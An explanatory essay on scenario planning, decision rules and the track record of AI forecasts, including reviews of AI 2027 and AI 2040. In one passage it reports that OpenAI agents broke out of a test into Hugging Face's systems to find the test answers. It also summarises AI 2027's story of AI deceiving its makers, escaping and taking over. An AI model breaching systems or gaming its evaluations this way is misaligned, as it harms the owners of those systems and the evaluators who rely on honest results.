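Historians disagree about how much any of this changed the company. Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operating strategy. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, went through Wack's papers and found that the scenarios had some influence, including on the British government, which Shell warned about the coming crisis. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell also used its scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Policymakers who read a scenario should probably ask what its author wants them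 to do.

Shell's later record is uneven too. Wilkinson and Kupers say that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) finds that the scenarios missed some major developments affecting Shell's ventures in Russia between 1994 and 2016. The 1973 episode shows that a small team can notice a coming disruption that ordinary forecasts leave out, but not how often such teams are right, since few people write about predicted crises that never happened.

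### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making to take advantage of computers' ability to run thousands of scenarios, far more than the few a small team can write. The method starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail, whereas the usual approach is to agree on the best available forecast and then find the plan that suits it.

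The analyst first decides what would count as failure, then tests the plan in many simulated futures, varying each uncertain assumption. A program then searches for conditions that the failures have in common. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, call this "scenario discovery", because each scenario is a set of futures in which the plan misses its goals. The analyst revises the plan for those futures and tests it again, until the remaining failures are acceptable or would cost too much to prevent.

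Suppose a government plans to test every AI model before its public release. In a simulation, the plan might work in most futures where companies release models soon after training them, but fail in most futures where companies use powerful models internally for months before releasing them. The government could then extend testing to internal use without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If the plan still failed when progress was very fast, the government could add an if-then commitment, a promise to restrict development if a stated signpost appeared. Officials would still have to judge whether the remaining failures were likely enough to worry about, but that is a narrower question than how likely AI is to cause disaster.

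The method's results are only as reliable as its model. An analyst studying a city's water supply has records of rainfall and demand, but nobody has a tested model of how superintelligence would behave, so ten thousand runs might all contain the same mistake. The share of runs in which a plan fails is not a probability, because it depends on which assumptions the analyst chose to vary and how widely.

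A government can use the idea without any simulation. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions design rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. Xavier took these possibilities from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which found that the evidence could not rule out any of its scenarios for AI up to 2030. Xavier notes that nobody has yet tested this framework.

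### Maximin and minimax regret

Planners who know how each plan performs in each future still have to choose a plan. Suppose dangerous AI might never arrive, might arrive slowly or might arrive fast, and the government can do nothing, prepare or restrict AI. The losses below are invented and include those caused by the plan itself. Restricting AI loses the most when the danger never arrives, because it takes away benefits and prevents no harm.

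| Plan | Never | Slow | Fast | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare | 3 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| Restrict | 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If a government planned only for the scenario it thought most likely, and that was "never", it would do nothing and would lose 100 if the danger arrived fast. Under maximin, the government compares each plan's worst loss and chooses to restrict, because 30 is less than 45 or 100.

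A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it loses than the best plan for that future. The **minimax regret** rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the danger arrives fast, the smallest possible loss is 20, so preparing, which loses 45, has a regret of 25. If the danger never arrives, the smallest possible loss is 0, so restricting, which loses 30, has a regret of 30. The largest regrets are 80 for doing nothing, 25 for preparing and 30 for restricting, so the government prepares.

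Now suppose that restricting led to a loss of 20 instead of 30 if the danger never arrived. The largest regret from restricting would fall to 20, and a government using minimax regret would switch from preparing to restricting, even though AI was as dangerous as before. The choice also depends on how well preparation works. If the loss from restricting were still 30, the government would restrict if preparing led to a loss of more than 50 in the fast future. Maximin is less sensitive to the loss from restricting, and a government using it would restrict until that loss rose above 45.

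Some people are willing to use rough probabilities. If only "never" and "fast" are possible, and *p* is the probability of "fast", the average losses are:

- 100*p* for doing nothing
- 3 + 42*p* for preparing
- 30 − 10*p* for restricting

Preparing beats doing nothing when *p* is above 3/58, or about 5 percent. Restricting beats preparing when *p* is above 27/52, or about 52 percent. So an official who puts the danger at 6 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent would both choose to prepare.

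The second threshold depends on how much would be lost by restricting AI in the "never" future. If the loss would be 20, the threshold falls to about 40 percent, and if it would be 10, to about 22 percent. Two officials who both put the danger at 30 percent could therefore disagree about policy because they disagree about how much a restriction would harm innovation. People debating AI spend a great deal of time on the probability of catastrophe, but in this example the choice depends as much on the loss from restriction as on that probability.

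One odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI, with losses of 60, 60 and 10. Nobody following the rule would choose the ban, because its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the fast future from 20 to 10, which raises the largest regret for preparing from 25 to 35. The largest regret for restricting stays at 30, so the government switches from preparing to restricting.

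Treating every future as equally likely doesn't avoid such problems. With equal weights, preparing has the lowest average loss in the original table, at about 19. But if a planner splits the fast future into two with the same losses, say one for an American system and one for a Chinese system, there are four equally likely futures and restricting has a slightly lower average loss than preparing. The choice of plan can therefore depend on how the planner divides the futures, even when the facts about AI are the same.

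### The maximin case for regulating AI

Tokson argues that uncertainty about a harm doesn't justify inaction, and uses maximin to support precautionary regulation of AI. Tokson notes that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, including those from pandemics and climate change.

Tokson then argues that when a technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" and its costs and benefits are uncertain, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson believes that AI meets both conditions, and that regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk is therefore better than waiting for clearer numbers. Tokson describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction.

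The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. In the table, a planner using maximin would choose restriction whether the chance of a fast arrival was one in two or one in a billion.

Tokson avoids this result by applying the rule only to nontrivial risks, and cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. But someone then has to decide whether a risk is trivial, which brings probability back into the argument. Surveys may not help much with that decision. In one large survey of AI experts, the answers varied with the phrasing of the questions, and Convergence Analysis quotes the survey's warning that they "should not be seen as a reliable guide to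 objective truth".

Even if 10 percent is right, that alone does not justify restriction. At a 10 percent chance of "fast" and a 90 percent chance of "never", the average losses in the example are 10 for doing nothing, about 7 for preparing and 29 for restricting. Tokson could fairly reply that extinction is far worse than a loss of 100. If the fast losses were 1,000 for doing nothing and 450 for preparing, the averages would be 100 and about 48, and restricting would be best, with an average still at 29. This assumes that restriction would still limit the loss to 20, however powerful the technology is.

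That assumption leads to another objection, that restriction may also have catastrophic outcomes. If careful countries slow down, a less careful one may build dangerous AI first. Advanced AI might also help people deal with other threats to humanity, as Convergence Analysis notes, so delaying it could leave them more exposed. If restricting could also lead to a loss of 100 in the fast future, a government following maximin would prepare instead. If every option could conceivably end in extinction, maximin would give no guidance.

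This problem has arisen in military planning. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) cite research showing that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Because of planning for that case, weapons were kept on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental nuclear war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson also blame the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction on the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty.

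Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it would block outweigh the harms of AI. That concession is sensible, but policymakers who weigh benefits against harms in this way are no longer following maximin. Tokson also compares regulation mostly with doing nothing or waiting, and much less with preparation, so the essay doesn't show that restricting AI is better than preparing for it.

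### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Many companies and governments use scenario planning, but researchers have seldom tested it. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds "surprisingly few" rigorous evaluations and says that the many success stories in the literature are very weak evidence. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, also note that little research has measured the effects of using scenarios and forecasts, even though Lempert has more reason than most to promote such methods.

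In early experiments with students, Paul Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect people's confidence in their judgments. Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. Their participants also reported making better decisions, but people can believe they have decided well when they haven't.

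Evidence from companies is more realistic but harder to interpret. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies which found that formal "strategic foresight" made them better at noticing and responding to change. But the survey can't show what those companies would have done without formal foresight, and firms that are already alert to change may be the ones that set up foresight teams.

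Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) support scenario planning, so the problems they report in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* carry some weight. They describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 major Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios or how the results had affected strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment or risk management. The study found that many were treating the exercise as "box-ticking". Companies could also pick scenarios that made them look good, because there is no common standard for judging a scenario's quality.

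Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. In one of the planning team's three scenarios, the center connected NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the traditional assumptions. The center gradually adopted the partnership idea anyway, and commercial spacecraft have carried NASA astronauts since 2020. As at Shell, the planners saw something important and most of the managers didn't act on it at first. This too is a single case, and one of the people who wrote it up had worked at NASA for more than thirty years.

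Failures like these are common enough that researchers have tried to explain them. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* says that well-made scenarios may not affect policy if they are irrelevant to decision-makers or lack their support. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and suggests that interviews beforehand can help show whether people in an organization are ready to listen. If they aren't, they may procrastinate, pass responsibility to others or defend a failing strategy.

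On this evidence, scenario planning can widen the range of possibilities people consider, and Chermack and colleagues cite research in which it led to more flexible strategies. Nobody has shown that organizations that use it make better decisions on average. Governments have reason to try it for AI because workshops are cheap, but they shouldn't assume a plan is sound just because it came from a scenario exercise.

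### How scenarios can mislead

Montgomery and Nelson support the careful use of scenarios, but warn that they can distort the judgment they are meant to improve. People tend to anchor on the first estimate they hear, so a single scenario can influence all their later estimates. They find events more likely when they can easily recall something similar, which is one reason armies prepare for a war like the last one. Imagining a future can also make it seem more probable than futures nobody has described.

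Fear makes this worse, because frightened people often stop distinguishing between what could happen and what probably will, an error called **probability neglect**. Montgomery and Nelson expect AI doomsday scenarios to have this effect and to draw attention away from duller but more likely dangers. Fiction can have a similar influence. President Clinton increased spending on biodefense after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller whose premise was biologically implausible. The novel was not evidence for the extra spending, though the spending may have been wise for other reasons.

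Adding events to a scenario can never make it more likely, because all of them have to happen. If a scenario needs five events, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 33 percent chance. Yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely, an error called the **conjunction fallacy**.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although the suspension alone must be at least as likely as both events together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension,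 which made the story easier to believe.

A detailed scenario such as AI 2027, a 2025 account of very rapid AI progress, is therefore almost certain to be wrong in some respects, even if its main idea is right. A planner can still use it to test a policy, but a reader who takes its vividness as a sign that it will come true may be misled. Optimistic stories can have the same weakness. Shell's planners made business as usual look doubtful by listing the three miracles it required, and anyone who expects AI to cause no serious trouble could similarly list what has to go right.

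Montgomery and Nelson recommend including ordinary scenarios as well as exotic ones, involving technical experts, and staying close to existing capabilities. The last recommendation would rule out many fanciful scenarios, but could make planners too timid. Even Shell's most extreme scenario in January 1973 put the price of oil too low.

In 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, that state and federal officials clashed over policy, and that policymakers had few ways to respond. Those weaknesses would have mattered in a natural epidemic too, so the exercise was useful even though the attack never came.

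## How well AI scenarios and forecasts have held up

Planners and critics both assume that AI is hard to predict. People have now made enough predictions with specific dates, about AI and technology generally, to test this assumption and to check whether the mistakes tend to go in one direction.

### Predicting the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a pioneer of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "okay" or better. About 45 percent met that standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their worst to human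 hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defense.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. They called a second list of 25 less likely innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one in favor, is a probability of about 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

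It is hard to know how difficult the predictions were, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Some predictions were also too vague to score reliably. The score falls when a predicted invention fails to appear, but not when the list omits an invention that did appear. Albright's result is good evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but weak evidence that people generally expect too much of technology.

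One-year forecasts aren't reliably right either. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, although the upper end of that range is three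 times the predicted time.

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, and several of them were still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
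| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected AI to have much more trouble coming up with new ideas than solving problems with known answers.

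Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the test scores. On the kind of curve AI progress tends to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who expects a two-point gain to be followed by another two-point gain will soon be far off.

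Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

These misses have a common cause. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue will all be too low, so the record is closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones. A slowdown in 2027 could make the same people look too optimistic. Forecasts have been too optimistic before. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for AI, recalls predictions in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that AI would stop making up facts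 within months.

Planners can reasonably cite Todd's results as a reason to include fast progress among their scenarios. A government that had relied on the typical forecast of 2025 would have had less time to prepare than it expected. But the forecasts were about abilities and sales, and doing better at mathematics than anyone predicted does not by itself make an AI more likely to escape human control.

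The results weaken the case for waiting for evidence, because waiting may leave less time to respond than critics assume. But they support the critics' distrust of numerical estimates of extinction. If superforecasters can't predict a company's revenue 18 months ahead, there is even less reason to trust their probabilities for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### What AI 2027 predicted

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. It is a scenario, a single detailed story, but they wanted people to judge it as a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote, and they said it was not a recommendation. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and restrictions on AI chip exports.

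The story follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI system to help build the next. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story has two endings. In one, humanity dies out. In the other, which the authors meant to be more hopeful, a few people gain an irreversible hold on power.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They considered 2027 much harder to predict because AI would by then be speeding up AI research, and they thought the changes described for that year could plausibly happen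 up to five times slower or faster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in February that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Counting all fifteen predictions equally would have given 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. By August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

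| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

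Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 also held up, according to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where the authors work. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, few ordinary people used them, and programmers found them valuable. The authors had expected AI to be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of the year, but it helped much less with other parts of the research than with coding, where it helped a good deal.

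By late 2026, one important measure was ahead of the scenario. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, the speedup due to AI has come five months earlier than in the scenario. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate.

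The authors are grading their own work, although they publish the details and chose the less flattering average. A more serious limitation is that the scores cover the part of the scenario that came from extending trends, so they provide little evidence of whether the authors can predict politics or what a superhuman AI would do.

### How the authors' dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this happening, were somewhat later. Enough readers misunderstood this that the authors added a note to the scenario in November 2025.

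During 2025, as progress fell behind the story, the authors moved their forecasts later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that date to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Kokotajlo's median moved again, to November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, although the two had worked on the same model and looked at the same data.

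The METR estimate then surprised them all. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Even in his version of their model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4 percent.

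These forecasters publicly moved their dates both earlier and later as the evidence changed, as they should. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for one milestone moved by about two years within eight months, so a government would be unwise to adopt a plan that works only if such a date is right.

### Forecast or thriller

Marcus, writing soon after *AI 2027* appeared, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thinks its narrative technique makes it convincing but the forecasting behind it is thin. He objects that new AI systems arrive with little explanation of how anyone built them, and that the scenario describes the president receiving a briefing where it should give a technical account. He also says that *AI 2027* describes no alternative futures and gives no probabilities for the main steps. He thinks more highly of an appendix on when AI might surpass human programmers,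 but points out that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50 percent chance of this by 2027.

Marcus also tries to calculate how likely the darker ending is. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments and gives each a 5 percent chance, which he considers generous. Multiplying these gives about four chances in 100 billion. Detailed stories are less likely than they feel, as the conjunction fallacy shows, but his result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the total would be about 0.4 percent, and at 80 percent it would be about 17 percent. The steps also aren't independent, because a company with an AI that speeds up research is more likely to achieve the next breakthrough. An equally detailed story in which AI turned out well would also get a tiny probability. The calculation doesn't estimate the chance of something broadly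 similar happening, which is what a planner needs to know.

Marcus was partly right about timing. He doubted that AI would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and the scenario's authors agree that it wasn't. But he also thought the scenario underestimated the time left to prepare "by years if not decades". At 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, the world would have been only about two to five months behind the scenario by August 2026.

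The predictions that frighten readers most, that AI systems will deceive their makers and take over, remain untested. In an earlier episode of the story, set in January 2027, researchers find that their AI might be able to escape, hack into other computers and survive on its own. Some of these abilities appeared earlier than in the story, in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. But the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and there is no sign that they were trying to survive.

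AI 2027 anticipated part of Marcus's complaint. It called its own task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. It argued that the attempt was still worthwhile, just as American forces benefit from playing out a war over Taiwan. Writing out the whole story made its authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right.

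Comparing *AI 2027* to a war game is a good defense of it as a scenario, but a weaker defense of it as a forecast. An army simulates an invasion of Taiwan to find weaknesses in its plans, and it can repeat the exercise many times with different assumptions. *AI 2027* has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, is closer to the military practice because it combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. But nobody can score those futures, because the office expects reality to include elements of each.

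Marcus also objects on political grounds. He shares the authors' wish to slow the race to build powerful AI, but fears that the scenario speeds it up by helping AI companies persuade investors that their goal is close, and by encouraging hawks in both the United States and China. He doesn't measure either effect. If he is right, publishing a scenario does harm even when nobody makes a rule because of it.

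### AI 2040 and scenario scrutiny

The same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. This one is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first locate almost all the world's AI chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so that no country or firm gets far ahead and outsiders can spot dangerous practices. If the deal collapses, the data centers built under it are destroyed, so that a renewed race would start from roughly where the old one stopped. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development once systems match top human experts, and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

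Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes wise choices "by narrative fiat", while its rivals must behave believably and cheat when it suits them. The story can therefore show whether the plan might work if a president adopted it, but not whether any president would. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Kokotajlo estimated a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. The authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan will happen.

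The plan would impose a very large restriction by forbidding companies to let AI rapidly improve itself, but some readers think it is too weak. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might find a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centers useless. The commenter wanted limits on what researchers may share with each other. The reply was that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

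The authors wrote *AI 2040* as a story partly to test their own proposals. They call this practice **scenario scrutiny**, which means writing down, step by step, a plausible future in which a policy makes things better, and seeing where the story breaks down. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the drafting of *AI 2040*. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had built a superhuman coder. Then they realized that neither country could easily trust such an agreement without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. They added a crash program to develop it at an earlier point in the story, and changed their real policy priorities to match.

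This result seems useful, whatever one thinks of the plan. It is easy to recommend a pause and overlook the missing technology until someone has to describe the day inspectors arrive. Critics of regulation can use the method too. The AI Futures Project notes that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has used scenarios to look for faults in AI bills. Someone who prefers to wait for evidence could likewise write out what that evidence would be, who would notice it, and what a government could still do by then.

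Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The authors compare the test to asking a builder for a blueprint, which a bad building may also have. The result also depends on the scenario. They argue that making AI companies pay for harm would do little in a world like *AI 2027*, where two rivals are racing and neither can risk stopping, but accept that it might work if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. They warn that writers can become attached to a story because they have imagined it in such detail, and recommend policies that would also work in many other futures.

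Alexander writes that the verification technology in the authors' plan would take one or two years to get ready, and in the interview Kokotajlo discussed a president who faces the decision in 2028 or 2029. By November, only four months after publishing the plan, the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the technology that makes the agreement trustworthy may come too late.

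### Forecasts as a guide to scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review RAND published in April 2026, recommends a way to depend less on a date. It examines forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked and revised it.

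They find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They take this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method alone, though people using the different methods read the same news and one another's work. The dates are much less reliable. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Changing the wording of a question about the same milestone could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

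Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Colleagues with similar training who see the same data often reach very different conclusions, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in August. The field also has few forecasts old enough to score, and leading tests of AI ability often become too easy within two years. Few independent reviewers have checked the most influential models.

Sarma and colleagues still see some predictive value in trends in computing power and investment. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build policy around a single date or probability. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle, particularly where nobody has prepared.

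The advice suits the evidence, since AI forecasts have shown that fast progress was possible but have not been accurate enough to predict when it would come. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and a takeover of a country by machines has no precedent, unlike wars and terrorist attacks.

The review partly addresses this by linking different policies to different evidence. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before they adjust training and employment programs. For safety and security, where harm could come quickly, the review advises them to watch what AI can do and whether it changes an existing danger, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. It also suggests developments that should prompt a rethink of slower scenarios, such as AI that completes several-week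 software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research.

They add that conditional forecasts would be more useful. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about what to do. It would help more to know how that chance would change if the government funded more testing or signed a treaty. AI may eventually make such estimates easy to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known whether they can do the same on conditional questions.

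## The comparison with regulating flying cars

Forecasts can't settle whether anyone will build superintelligence, so people often argue from older technologies instead. One common comparison is with flying cars, and people use it to reach opposite conclusions. In one version, early rules look absurd:

1. Governments shouldn't write rules for a machine nobody has built. Rules for flying cars, before there were any, would have been useless or harmful.
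2. Nobody has built superintelligence.
3. So governments shouldn't write rules for it.

In the other, early thinking looks sensible:

1. If flying cars might one day fill the sky, it is worth thinking in advance about airspace, noise and crashes.
2. Superintelligence might one day exist.
3. So it is worth thinking in advance about what it could do and how to respond.

A person can accept both arguments, since one is against restriction and the other is for preparation. They conflict only if critics use the flying car comparison to dismiss contingency planning, or if planners use the case for preparation to justify a ban.

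Both arguments assume that superintelligence resembles a flying car in the ways that matter. Several governments have regulated flying cars before anyone could buy a ride in one, though the argument against rules implies that no sensible government would.

### Jets, Mars and the first airplanes

Some similar comparisons are well known. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, imagined someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He pointed out that people built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards. If they had put safety first, he said, "no one would ever have built a plane".

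Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used jets rather than flying cars in his comparison. In 2023 TechSpot quoted him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Gizmodo reported a similar remark about regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* sets that comparison in the mid-1920s.

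LeCun argues that engineers can't make a machine safe until they have a credible design for it, and that once they have one, they make it safe gradually by finding and fixing faults. He accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and airplanes have, but he doesn't accept that they could wipe out humanity.

The history of jets partly supports LeCun. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so an engineer could have answered LeCun's question that year by mentioning broken turbine blades or burning fuel. But nobody could have written a rule in 1930 to prevent what happened to the Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in flight within three months in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal.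 Manufacturers then changed their designs.

Governments had prepared for jets without knowing it. In 1926, about when LeCun's imaginary regulator would have been at work, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The law didn't mention jets, but when they arrived, officials already had inspectors, legal powers and experience of studying crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that early in the industrial revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might be like, but futile to try to predict electricity.

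Zuckerberg is right that flight came before flight safety, since the Wright brothers flew 23 years before the 1926 law. But *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) blames the failure to regulate airlines early for many deaths, and gives strong regulation part of the credit for how safe flying is now. Aviation is therefore an odd example to use against safety rules in general, though it is better evidence that detailed rules have to wait until there is detailed knowledge to base them on.

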